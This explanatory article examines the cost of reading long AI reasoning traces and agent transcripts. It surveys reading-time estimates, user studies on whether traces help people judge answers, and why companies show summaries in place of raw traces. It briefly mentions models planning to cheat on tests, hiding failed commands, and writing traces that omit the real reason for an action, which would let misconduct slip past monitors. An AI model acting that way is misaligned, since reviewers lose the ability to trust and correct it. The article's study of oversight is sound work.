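# The cost of reading long AI reasoning traces, for users, reviewers and auditors

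## What is a reasoning trace, and how long does it take to read one?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out working notes before it answers. Given a maths problem or a bug to fix, it produces hundreds or thousands of words of intermediate text and then a short reply. The intermediate text is its reasoning trace, which many researchers call its chain of thought. People read traces to check whether an answer is right, or to find out what an AI system did while nobody was watching. Longer traces take longer to read, but the training that makes these models good at reasoning mostly doesn't account for reading time, because it scores a model on its answers.

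### What the model writes

Models read and write text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. A trace is made of the same kind of tokens as an answer, and Ronacher (2026) writes in *What Is Reasoning* that traces are just text. The model learns to emit a special marker, its scratch work, a second marker, and then the reply. A simple program sends the scratch work and the reply to different places.

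Here is an invented example. Suppose someone asks for the average speed of a cyclist who climbs a hill at 10 km/h and comes back down the same road at 30 km/h. A model might write:

> The speeds are 10 and 30, so the average is (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 km/h. Wait, the rider spends longer going up than coming down, so the two speeds shouldn't count equally. Say the road is 30 km long. Going up takes 3 hours and coming down takes 1 hour. That's 60 km in 4 hours, or 15 km/h. Let me try another length to be safe. For 15 km, going up takes 1.5 hours and coming down takes half an hour. That's 30 km in 2 hours, which is 15 km/h again. The answer is 15 km/h.

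The user then gets "15 km/h" and perhaps a line of explanation. The trace opens with a false start, corrects it at "Wait", and then devotes a third of its length to a recheck that changes nothing. Real traces contain many such false starts, corrections and rechecks. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović and Patel (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, whose traces anyone can read, kept returning to versions of the problem it had already explored, which hindered it from trying new ones.

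The raw trace is the reasoning text exactly as the model wrote it. Anyone can download and run an open model and see its raw trace. Companies with closed models usually withhold it and return a reasoning summary, a shorter text that a second model typically writes. When a model works as an agent, running commands, searching the web or sending messages, there is also a transcript, the full record of its reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned.

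Reasoning traces are long because of how the models are trained. Developers train reasoning models largely on a verifiable reward, a score for a final answer that software can check, such as the number at the end of a maths problem. A model that tries a second method or rechecks its arithmetic gets more answers right, so training strengthens those habits, and the score has no penalty for the extra tokens. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) traces the approach to OpenAI's o1, with DeepSeek-R1 bringing it to open models, and says that a reasoning model may write orders of magnitude more tokens than an ordinary one on the same test.

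Developers can discourage long traces by adding a length penalty, which lowers the reward as the trace grows. They can also train on a preference reward, a score derived from people's or models' choices between pairs of outputs. Users can often choose an effort setting. Ronacher points out that in OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, this setting is a line in the instructions before the conversation ("Reasoning: low"), and the model has learned in training how much to write for each setting.

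### Who reads it

The most familiar reader is a user who doubts the answer they were given. They want to find the step where it could have gone wrong and would rather skip the rest.

A rater works for the developer, often through a contractor, and compares pairs of outputs. The developer uses these choices as data for a preference reward. When the job includes reading traces, the rater wants enough evidence to make a defensible choice and move on to the next pair.

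The developer's own safety reviewers read traces to find misconduct, such as the model planning to cheat on a test or concealing that a command had failed. Most traces they read will contain no misconduct, so they are looking for a handful of passages.

An outside auditor has to establish what happened from a record that someone else supplies, then defend the finding to people who may dispute it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a running example in which an agent worked for 22 minutes and took 98 actions, but changed only two things in the outside world. It renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. An auditor who starts with only the transcript has to go through the other actions, or trust some filter, before concluding that those two changes are the ones that matter.

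An automated monitor is a model that reads another model's trace or actions and flags errors or misconduct. It uses computing time instead of human attention, but a person still has to open the trace and decide whether each alert was right.

The review burden is the time and attention a person needs to read a trace and check its contents. It has several parts, which grow at different rates.

### Reading, following and checking

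Reading every sentence of the cyclist trace takes about 25 seconds. Following it takes a little longer, because the reader has to see why the 20 had to be discarded and why trying a second road length tests the first result. Legibility is how easily a given reader can read and follow a trace. A trace that is clear to a physicist may confuse a journalist or a small model. Researchers haven't settled on one way to measure legibility. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) lists earlier definitions. Some are based on whether a human can read and follow the trace, and another on how well a weak model can reject a stronger model's bad answers.

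Checking a trace is different from following it. Somebody who checks the cyclist's trace has to redo 60 divided by 4 and also consider a question missing from the trace, whether "average speed" means total distance over total time. (By convention it does.) A reader can follow every line of an argument and miss that a premise is false. A short trace can still take a lot of work to check. Roytburg and colleagues give the extreme case, a one-sentence trace stating that the answer is 5. It takes a second to read but has no steps to follow, so the only way to check it is to solve the problem.

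None of this shows how faithful the trace is, meaning how far it reflects the process that produced the answer. The cyclist puzzle is old, so it may have appeared many times in the model's training data, and the model may have had the answer, 15, available before it wrote any working. In that case, the derivation is correct but played no part in producing the answer. Reading more carefully won't reveal this, because the words could be the same either way.

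In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) describes an apparent case of such recall, found while preparing a study of costs. Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, correctly answered two problems from the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, with about 10 output tokens each, too few to contain any hidden reasoning. For the problems in the same positions in the 2026 exam, held after the model's stated knowledge cutoff, it used 755 and 1,627 tokens, though the visible reply was still one short line. The problems differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the model sometimes recalling an answer without working it out.

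How much faithfulness matters depends on who is reading. A user checking a sum can ignore it, because a valid derivation gives the right answer whatever went on inside the model. A safety reviewer needs to know why the model acted as it did, and would be misled by a harmless-looking trace that omits the real reason. A related idea, monitorability, is how reliably a monitor can detect errors or misconduct from a model's trace and actions. A trace that leaves out much of what drove the answer may still be monitorable, as long as the model writes down the incriminating part.

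### Minutes per trace

Of all these costs, plain reading is the easiest to estimate:

minutes = tokens × 0.75 / reading speed in words per minute

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, and the average of 300 given in many textbooks is too high.

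Roytburg and colleagues gave 12 open models the same sets of competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic problems, and counted every model's tokens with the same tool. The averages ranged from 686 tokens a trace for Google's Gemma-3-12B to 5,716 for NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-32B. At 238 words a minute, a trace of average length takes about 2 minutes to read for the first model and about 18 for the second.

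A million tokens would take about 52 hours to read, and the longest agent runs far exceed a million tokens. That many tokens would fill roughly 1,500 A4 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page on one of Anthropic's models by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

| Tokens | Words | At 300 words a minute | At 238 | At 175 | At 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 686 | 515 | 1.7 min | 2.2 min | 2.9 min | 4.0 min |
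| 5,716 | 4,287 | 14 min | 18 min | 24 min | 33 min |
| 1,000,000 | 750,000 | 42 hours | 52 hours | 71 hours | 96 hours |

Reading times calculated at 238 words a minute are a lower bound for anyone who means to check the text. Brysbaert included only studies of reading for comprehension or fun, and excluded proofreading and studying for facts. The participants were mostly university students reading in their native language. One of the studies also tested people from outside the university, who read 218 words a minute, compared with 248 for the students. Long words also slow everyone down, and a trace about organic chemistry or a payment system contains many of them.

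The 130 in the last column comes from an old classroom test and is probably the closest figure in Brysbaert's review to a checking speed. Several twentieth-century tests asked students to find a word that spoiled the sense of a short paragraph. Undergraduates read about 310 words a minute when the paragraphs were at primary-school level. On the Minnesota version, which used college-level paragraphs, students read 154 words a minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. Harder text therefore seems to have cut the speed by half or more on much the same task. An out-of-place word is also far easier to spot than a wrong step in a proof, because checking a step usually means going back to an earlier line to see what it established.

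Brysbaert reports that the reading researcher Carver also estimated slower reading for harder goals: 200 words a minute for someone who expects a test on the text, and 138 for someone memorizing it. Carver thought of these rates as separate gears, like a car's. Brysbaert didn't find one effect the gear idea might predict, faster reading on short tests than on long ones, but the slower rates for harder goals don't depend on that idea.

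Skimming lowers the estimate. Carver put skimming at 450 words a minute and scanning for a particular word at 650. Even at 650, a million tokens would take 19 hours, though a reader who knows which word to look for can find it instantly with a search box. The estimate also assumes 0.75 words per token, which is a rule of thumb for ordinary prose. Equations and code use more tokens per word, so a trace full of algebra contains fewer words than the formula gives, but people probably don't read a page of algebra any faster for that reason.

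The 52-hour estimate calls for particular caution because it is far longer than the reading times that were studied. The longest study in Brysbaert's collection had people read for 80 minutes per condition, which is well above the 18-minute estimate.

### How long traces run in 2026

Some current models write very little reasoning on questions of everyday size. *AI4Fire* (2026) tested several models on questions about wildfires at their default settings. The median number of reported reasoning tokens ranged from 0 to 55 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which would take at most ten seconds to read, and from 197 to 1,158 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which would take about half a minute to four minutes. The true figures may be higher, because the test capped responses at 1,536 tokens and Gemini came close to the cap on about a hundred items. The reported count for the Claude models was zero, but they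 may still have done some reasoning.

Reasoning traces for hard mathematics take longer to read. *The Endless Exam* (2026), a benchmark that asks for mathematical constructions, tested three models at high effort with access to code and the web. Dividing its token totals by its 69 evaluations gives an average of about 2,600 reasoning tokens for Astra (8 minutes of reading), 6,200 for Luna, another OpenAI model (19 minutes), and at least 9,700 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (at least half an hour). Reasoning made up less than half of what each model wrote, so reading the code and answers too would take at least twice as long.

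The average length of a reasoning trace can hide wide variation. Companies that withhold their traces still charge for them, so one can roughly estimate a trace's length from the bill. Moon ran Claude Fable 5 once on each of the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, and it got them all right. The median call cost $0.105, the mean $0.216 and the most expensive $1.99. At the price listed by Artificial Analysis (2026), $50 per million output tokens, that is roughly 2,100, 4,300 and 40,000 tokens. A reader would need 7 minutes for the median output and about two hours for the longest. Wani and colleagues warn about this pattern, in which a few problems produce extremely long traces and raise the mean. Those long traces disrupt the schedule of a reviewer with a fixed number of hours.

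Transcripts of agent runs can take hours to read, rather than minutes. *Interlock* (2026) reports on 32,370 completed runs by two open models from the Qwen family. The average transcript had 84,293 tokens, with 28 model turns and 42 tool calls, and would take nearly four and a half hours to read. One run in twenty had more than 171,549 tokens, which would take over nine hours to read.

Much of a transcript isn't the model's own writing. *TrajLong* (2026) describes transcripts of similar size, averaging 82,590 tokens for coding tasks and 65,910 for web search. In its training data, a model learns to produce only 22.5% of the coding tokens and 9.8% of the search tokens, and the rest serve as context. If those shares are a fair guide to how much the agent wrote, its own words would take about an hour to read for a coding run and 20 minutes for a search run. A checker also needs the files and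 search results that the reasoning is about, which are in the rest of the transcript.

In other settings the agents write a lot themselves. *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026) gave models up to an hour per session to work out sets of logical rules. Most of the larger models generated between 23,000 and 160,000 tokens, including reasoning. Reading 160,000 tokens would take more than eight hours.

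The most extreme cases are long-running simulations. Runs of Vending-Bench exceed 20 million tokens, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, even though the individual decisions are simple. Reading one would take over 1,000 hours, about half a working year. The paper also warns against using length to measure how hard a task was, because repeated failures can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty. Records are often long because something kept going wrong, and the reader then has to read the model's mistakes as well as its useful work.

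Some of the newest models write less than their predecessors. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Astra at its highest effort used a third of the tokens of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before it, on coding tasks for agents. On the firm's broader Intelligence Index, a mix of difficult tasks, Astra averaged 27,000 output tokens per task and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 78,000 for the same score. (Output here includes the answer as well as the reasoning.)

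By contrast, Anthropic's newer models have used more tokens. Fable 5.1 used about 1.7 times the output tokens of Fable 5. Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026, generated 275 million tokens over the whole index at its highest effort, compared with a median of 72.8 million for comparable models. The effort setting makes a larger difference than either change of model. Fable 5.1 used 13.1 million output tokens at its lowest setting and 143.7 million at its highest, and its score rose from 58 to 66 on the version of the index then in use.

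## Do people who read a raw trace understand it and judge the answer better?

Experiments since 2025 have so far found that people gain little from the time they spend reading raw traces. People rated raw traces as harder to follow than shorter versions of the same reasoning, and they could rarely tell which sentence of a trace had led to which. Two experiments on whether a trace helps people judge the answer had opposite results. In one, readers of raw traces did worse than people who saw only the answer, and in the other they did slightly better.

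### How readers rate raw traces

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 people to rate the reasoning behind a model's answers. Each person saw five examples, each with a short list of facts about somebody's life, a question about which of those facts were true at the same time, the model's answer, and the reasoning. One group of 25 read raw traces from DeepSeek-R1. A second group read summaries of those traces, each under 100 words, and a third read explanations that a model wrote afterwards. The fourth group read traces that were correct by construction, because a program produced them by picking out the relevant facts.

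The raw traces scored lowest on every question about legibility. Asked whether they could follow each step without confusion, people gave the raw traces 3.46 on a scale of 1 to 5, the summaries 4.54 and the program's traces 4.84. At the end of the session, those who had read raw traces rated the mental demand of the work at 4.65 and their frustration at 4.58, compared with 2.87 and 2.04 in the summary group.

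Bhambri and colleagues also trained four small models on each kind of text, and three of the four answered most accurately after training on the same raw traces. The program's traces, which people found easiest to follow, were among the worst for training. A developer who selects traces for how well they train a model therefore has no reason to expect that people will be able to read them. However, the largest of these models had 8 billion parameters, and the questions were all of one type.

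The ratings need some care. Bhambri and colleagues call them medians, but the median of 25 whole-number answers has to be a whole number, so they are probably averages. An average of 25 whole numbers can't be 4.65 either, so a few answers may be missing. Raw traces and summaries differed significantly on effort and frustration, but the difference in mental demand narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). That difference was 1.8 points on a five-point scale, which should have been easy to detect with groups of this size, so it's hard to see how the ratings and the test can both be right. The paper also gives the number of participants as 100 in some places and 125 in another.

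A larger limitation is that participants didn't have to find a mistake or decide whether an answer was right. They rated how easy a trace felt, so a smooth explanation with a false premise could have scored well. One rated quality was "faithfulness", but the questions used to measure it were about gaps in the reasoning and consistency with the listed facts, which a reader can judge from the page.

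### Which sentence led to which

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) gave readers questions with right and wrong answers, asking which earlier sentence in a trace had influenced a later one.

To find the correct answers, Levy and colleagues deleted one earlier sentence, kept the rest of the trace, and had the model write the later sentence again. The model always picked its most probable next token, so the output couldn't change by chance. If the new sentence differed in meaning from the original, the deleted sentence had influenced the original. A second model scored the similarity of the two versions from 0 to 10, and the researchers used only the clear cases at either end of the scale.

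Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 of these questions, with bonuses for the top scorers. The traces came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B working on simple school maths. Each question had four earlier sentences marked, exactly one of which had influenced the later sentence. As a hint, participants also saw the opening words of what the model would have written without the influencing sentence.

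Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant got 48%. Participants scored 38% on DeepSeek's traces and 21%, below chance, on Qwen's. Neither a scientific background nor familiarity with reasoning traces helped. People typically spent 44 seconds on a question, and those who took longer were no more accurate. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants picked the same sentence, but that sentence was correct only 40% of the time.

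One of the published examples shows why the test is so hard. In the problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One of the four options is an earlier sentence that gives the sprint length, and most readers would probably pick it. The correct option is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that remark, the model would have started its next sentence differently. Deleting the sentence that gives the sprint length made no difference, presumably because the problem also gives it.

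The example also shows a weakness of the method. When a fact appears twice, deleting one copy may change nothing even if the model relies on the fact. The test also counts a change in the direction of the prose the same as a change in the logic. A score of 29% therefore means that people learned very little from the arithmetic about what made the model write its next sentence, not that they failed to follow it, which an educated adult could do unaided. This is a problem mainly for safety reviewers, whose job resembles this test much more than checking a sum does.

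### Judging the answer

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 participants answered ten logic questions in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with a chatbot next to the questions. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, another saw a short summary of its reasoning with each answer, and the third saw the full trace before each answer. The chatbot was right on five of the ten questions, so anyone who copied all its answers would score 5.

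| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate of their score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Average overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 43.9 | 45.6 | 45.2 |
| Average length of session | 43 min | 59 min | 51 min |

The full-trace group got about 0.7 fewer questions right than the answer-only group, while summaries did not change the score. People in all three groups believed they had got about eight right, so the full-trace group was unaware of doing worse. Both full traces and summaries raised trust in the AI. The small differences in workload were well within what chance would produce.

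The full-trace group's results don't by themselves show that reading long traces makes people reason worse, because that group also used a different model. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5's raw traces, so Fernandes and colleagues used GPT-5 for the first two groups and a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, for the third. They chose questions on which the two models had equal scores, but the smaller model may still write less clearly, make more persuasive mistakes, or give worse replies to follow-up questions, which participants could ask as often as they liked.

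The second difference was that people in the full-trace group had to press a button to see the final answer, and they could do so only once the trace had finished. The other groups didn't have to do this. Fernandes and colleagues added the button so that people would engage with the trace and form their own view first, and they argue that it should have helped. If so, full traces do more harm than they measured. That's plausible, but no group read full traces without a button, so they can't separate the effects of the trace, the model and the button.

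The comparison between summaries and bare answers is easier to interpret because both groups used GPT-5. Summaries raised trust by 0.22 points on a five-point scale but did not increase the number of correct answers.

Session times are a poor measure of reading time here because they include questionnaires, typing, and waiting for the model to write. Both trace groups also answered three extra rating questions after every problem. The summary group took eight minutes longer than the full-trace group, even though it had less to read.

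In the full-trace group, 35% of participants said they mainly took the chatbot's answers, slightly more than the 27.5% in the summary group. In the full-trace group, 21% said they worked out their own answer first and then compared it with the chatbot's, slightly fewer than the 28.6% who compared answers in the summary group. About one in ten people in the full-trace group found the trace a burden, and some of them asked the chatbot to shorten it.

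Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, came closer to testing whether a trace helps someone judge an answer, because judging answers was the participants' only task. They recruited high school graduates because they wanted readers who could follow the working but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each participant saw eight problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. DeepSeek-R1 had answered half of them correctly, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct verdict. All groups saw answers from the same model, which avoids the main problem in Fernandes and colleagues' design.

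People who saw only the answer judged its correctness accurately 53.8% of the time, barely better than chance. A summary of up to 250 words raised that to 56.2%, and the raw trace raised it to 60.4%. Readers of raw traces did better almost entirely because they accepted more of the correct answers, 75% compared with 60% for people who saw only the answer. Both groups accepted 54% of the wrong answers.

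Palod and colleagues write that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that traces increase false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Their figures don't support the second claim, since false trust was lower with the raw trace (41.9%) than with the answer alone (47.3%). But the trace didn't help readers reject wrong answers, which is the main thing one would want from it.

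The seven-point benefit could also easily be luck, because each group had only 25 people and about 200 verdicts. The same caution applies to the results for the format that Palod and colleagues favour, a pair of short arguments for and against the answer. That format matched the raw trace's overall accuracy, and people who read it accepted fewer of the wrong answers (47%).

The two experiments are consistent with raw traces having a small benefit or a small harm, but a large benefit looks unlikely, at least for readers like these. The lower score in the first experiment might be due to the smaller model, and the higher score in the second might be due to chance.

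### What readers prefer

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested whether people like the formats that help them most. If they did, developers could ask them what to show. The study used 50 people recruited through announcements in class. The researchers had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge in six formats, and kept only the problems it got right in all six. They then planted a single error in some of the solutions and asked people to find it.

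Five of the six formats showed reasoning, and the sixth gave only the answer. The simplest reasoning was a list of steps. Another format showed one of five attempts and how many of those attempts agreed on the answer. In the other three, which were more structured, the model wrote a plan before carrying it out, split the problem into smaller questions, or filled in a general template.

| Format | Chosen as favourite | False alarms on correct solutions | Planted errors located | Ease of understanding (1 to 5) |
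|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.66 |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.12 |
| Best of five attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.61 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.62 |
| Smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.28 |
| Template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.08 |

People liked the plan followed by a solution best, but with it they located only 57% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 19% of the correct solutions. With plain steps, they located nearly all the errors and raised the fewest false alarms. They voted the smaller-questions format best for pinpointing errors, and they did locate 90% of the errors in it, but they also raised more false alarms than in any other format.

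These percentages come from very few people. The favourite format beat plain steps by 13 votes to 11. Each participant looked for errors in only one problem, which they saw in all six formats, so each format received at most 50 verdicts, split between correct and faulty versions. The false alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% would be consistent with two and five mistakes out of 26. The gap in located errors, 95.5% against 57.1%, is harder to attribute to chance.

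How far preference and performance diverge also depends on the question people are asked. When Lim and colleagues asked how easy each solution was to understand, plain steps came first, and they also got the most votes for making errors easy to detect. People seem to have known which format they could check, but they didn't choose their overall favourite on that basis.

Palod and colleagues found a similar pattern with real raw traces. Readers said that a raw trace had helped them see how the model reached its answer in 56.5% of cases, the lowest figure for any kind of explanation. The highest figure, 83%, was for a short argument that the answer was correct, which a model had written afterwards without seeing the trace. But readers judged answers correctly slightly less often with these arguments (58.3%) than with raw traces (60.4%).

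When readers found a raw trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their verdicts were right. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer only 36% of the time, and 67% of their verdicts were right. The 67% is high partly because most of the answers in those cases were wrong. Still, finding a trace helpful was more closely associated with accepting the answer than with judging it correctly.

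In Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, the people who scored lowest rated their traces 79 out of 100 for usefulness. Both trace groups found the chatbot more interesting and exciting than the answer-only group did. Overestimating one's score was more strongly associated with this enjoyment than with trust.

### When people bother to check

One explanation for these weak results is that readers had little reason to check the answers. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people use an AI's explanation to check its answer when checking takes less effort than doing the task themselves and avoiding a mistake is worth that effort. Otherwise, people accept the answer or work the problem out alone.

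Vasconcelos and colleagues put this in words, but a simple version in symbols makes it easier to apply. Let B be the value of a right answer and p the reader's estimate of the chance that the AI is wrong. Accepting the answer takes no effort and is worth (1 − p) × B on average. If checking always leads to the right answer, it is worth B minus the cost of checking. Checking is then the best choice when

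cost of checking < p × B, and cost of checking < cost of doing the task

If a right answer earns 50 cents and the reader thinks the AI is wrong one time in five, checking the answer is worth at most 10 cents to the reader. If a right answer earns one cent, checking is worth at most a fifth of a cent, and hardly anyone would check.

Longer traces take more time to check, but they don't change the chance that the answer is wrong or the value of a right one. An average trace from the wordiest model in Roytburg and colleagues' comparison takes about 18 minutes to read, which costs $9 for someone whose time is worth $30 an hour. If they expect one answer in ten to be wrong, reading the trace is worthwhile only when a right answer is worth more than $90, even before counting the time needed to verify its steps.

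To test their account, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. The AI suggested one of four exits and was usually right. In some conditions it also explained its answer, either by highlighting a path on the maze or by giving the same path in words (such as "left, up, right, up"). When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path could catch the mistake.

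Highlighting the path made people less likely to accept wrong exits in the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Written directions were tedious to trace, and people who got them accepted wrong exits about as often as people who got no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, which made the mistake hard to miss, nobody accepted a wrong exit, but only 15 people tried that version. Raising the bonus from one cent to 50 cents per maze also made people more careful.

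A raw trace is more like the written directions than the highlighted path, so this account predicts that people will often go along with the model without checking. The full-trace group in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment did end up closest to the model's own score of 5. Fernandes and colleagues see their result as evidence against the account, because they take the account to predict that effortful explanations reduce unwarranted reliance on AI. The maze experiments found the reverse, so the result fits the account better than Fernandes and colleagues suggest.

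The effort of checking can explain why a trace fails to help, but not why it would hurt. Written directions in the mazes neither helped nor harmed, whereas the full-trace group scored below people who had no explanation. Something else must explain that lower score, such as persuasive prose or the switch to a weaker model.

The results for summaries also fit the account poorly. Summaries should have taken less effort to check than full traces, yet people who read them did no better than people who saw only the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that checking an explanation of a reading-comprehension question takes about as much effort as answering the question. The same could be true of LSAT questions, which would explain the result. But one could explain any disappointing result this way unless the experiment measured the effort of checking separately, and none of the experiments with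 traces did.

The account predicts that explanations help most where the reader would struggle alone. Palod and colleagues' data allow a partial test of this, because the researchers asked people beforehand whether they could solve each problem. When people said they couldn't solve a problem, their verdicts were right 59% of the time with a raw trace and 47% with the answer alone. When they said they knew how to solve it immediately, their verdicts were right 64% of the time with the trace and 80% without it. These subgroups are small, but the pattern fits the prediction. Under the account, checking should also have led people to reject more of the wrong answers, but overall they accepted just as many with the trace as without it.

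Levy and colleagues' result shows a limit of the account, which deals with whether people are willing to make an effort and assumes that the effort would help. Their participants could earn bonuses and spent most of a minute on each question, but those who took longer did no better. A higher bonus won't help when the words of a trace don't reveal which sentence influenced which.

### Conflicting results on workload

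Bhambri and colleagues found that raw traces were far more taxing than summaries, but Fernandes and colleagues found no difference, even though both studies used questions from the same standard workload questionnaire.

The most likely reason is that people were rating different tasks. Bhambri and colleagues' participants only had to read the reasoning and rate it, so a tiresome trace made the whole task tiresome. In the other experiment, people were solving logic puzzles, which are demanding with or without a trace. They could also skim whatever the chatbot wrote, so a long trace need not have tired them, and more than a third of the full-trace group mainly took the chatbot's answers.

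The traces also came from different models, and the odd statistics in Bhambri and colleagues' paper make the size of the effect uncertain. But if skimming is the main reason, a designer can learn very little from a low workload score, because it could mean either that the trace was easy to read or that nobody read it.

### Short traces, long records

None of these experiments used traces as long as those of current agents. Levy and colleagues' traces dealt with school arithmetic. Lim and colleagues' solutions averaged about four steps, and GPT-5 wrote them as part of its visible answer, so they weren't raw traces. Even with solutions this short, people disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer. Their agreement scored between 0.11 and 0.37, depending on the format, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

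The other two experiments on judging answers used full traces from reasoning models, but the session times limited how much people could read. Palod and colleagues planned about 20 minutes for eight problems, or two and a half minutes each. At 238 words a minute, that is enough to read about 600 words, including the problem itself. Fernandes and colleagues' full-trace group had about five minutes per question, enough for about 1,200 words if they did nothing but read. At the same speed, the average agent transcript in *Interlock* would take nearly four and a half hours to read.

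The experiments therefore cover material a willing reader could read in one sitting, and even so the gains were small or absent. They varied the format of the reasoning but never its length alone, so they can't show how quickly understanding declines as a trace gets longer. Most readers of an agent's transcript will have to decide which parts to skip, but nobody in these experiments had to find a few important lines in hours of text.

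## What do AI companies show users in place of the raw trace, and why?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold their leading models' raw traces from most people and offer summaries, which developers now usually have to request. The companies' reasons include making the reasoning easier to read, protecting it from rivals, and keeping the trace useful for monitoring. Saving readers time may explain what the companies show in consumer apps, but it can't explain why they refuse the raw trace to developers who want to read it.

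### How the raw trace disappeared

OpenAI started the practice of showing users a model-written summary instead of the raw trace in September 2024, when it announced o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). It acknowledged that this had disadvantages, and tried to make up for some of them by teaching o1 to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer. The terms were worse for developers, who reach the model through an API (an interface that lets one program call another), than for ChatGPT users. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison (2024) objected that developers would pay for reasoning tokens they never saw.

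In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek let everyone read the whole trace of its R1 model. According to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, an essay on what AI companies disclose, this was hugely popular and put pressure on Western companies to open their traces too. For a few months, Anthropic displayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking without summarizing it, and Google let developers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw thoughts in AI Studio, its website for trying out its models. Google replaced those thoughts with summaries in May 2025.

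Anthropic restricted access to its traces more gradually. When it released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in 2025, it wrote that a smaller model summarized only the longest traces, about 5% of them, and that users saw the rest in full. *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, a forum discussion, quotes this statement. Anthropic wrote something similar about Sonnet 4.5, but dropped the statement from its reports on Opus 4.5 and 4.6. People in the discussion disagreed about what the omission meant. Because the traces read so naturally, one person thought most were still raw, while another suspected that Anthropic had begun to summarize many more, perhaps all.

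Anthropic's current guide for developers, *Thinking*, states that they never receive the raw trace, whatever display setting they choose. Models up to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 return a summary by default. Opus 4.7 and later models return an empty field unless the developer asks for a summary. In early 2026, Anthropic also hid thinking from the screen in Claude Code, its programming tool.

### From the model to the screen

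When someone types a question into an app that uses Claude, the model writes its raw trace on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic sends the app an encrypted copy, which the app can't read but can return with the next request so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. If the developer has asked for a summary, a second model summarizes the trace and the app receives the summary too. The first model never receives the summary. The app then shows the user the answer, with or without the summary.

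Developers can also choose to receive only progress updates, which are notes some Claude models write between tool calls about what they just found and what they will do next. Anthropic was still testing this option in late 2026. The developer gets only a summary of each note, usually in a sentence or two.

None of these choices changes what the customer pays. In an example from OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a response contains 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning. The customer pays for all of them but can read only about 14%. If a response reaches its token limit while the model is still reasoning, the customer may pay for the reasoning and get no answer.

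| Provider | What the API returns by default | What a developer can request |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, since Opus 4.7 | Answer, with an empty field for thinking | Summary, or progress updates only |
| OpenAI | Answer and a count of reasoning tokens | Summary, in some cases only after verifying the organization |
| Google | Answer and a count of thinking tokens | Summary |

OpenAI wrote its guide for GPT-5.5, but the policy seems to have carried over to newer models. Vercel, which resells access to many models, still tells developers to request summaries when they use GPT-6 Astra. A request doesn't always produce a summary. Developers complained of empty summaries in *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, where a reply about GPT-5.2 said occasional empty ones were expected.

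### Is it for the reader's benefit?

Google has defended summaries on grounds of readability. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, answered complaints in *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum. He wrote that very few people read the thoughts in the Gemini app, and that summaries made it a better product. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, said his team hid thinking because most people don't look at it. Neither gave a figure for how many users read it.

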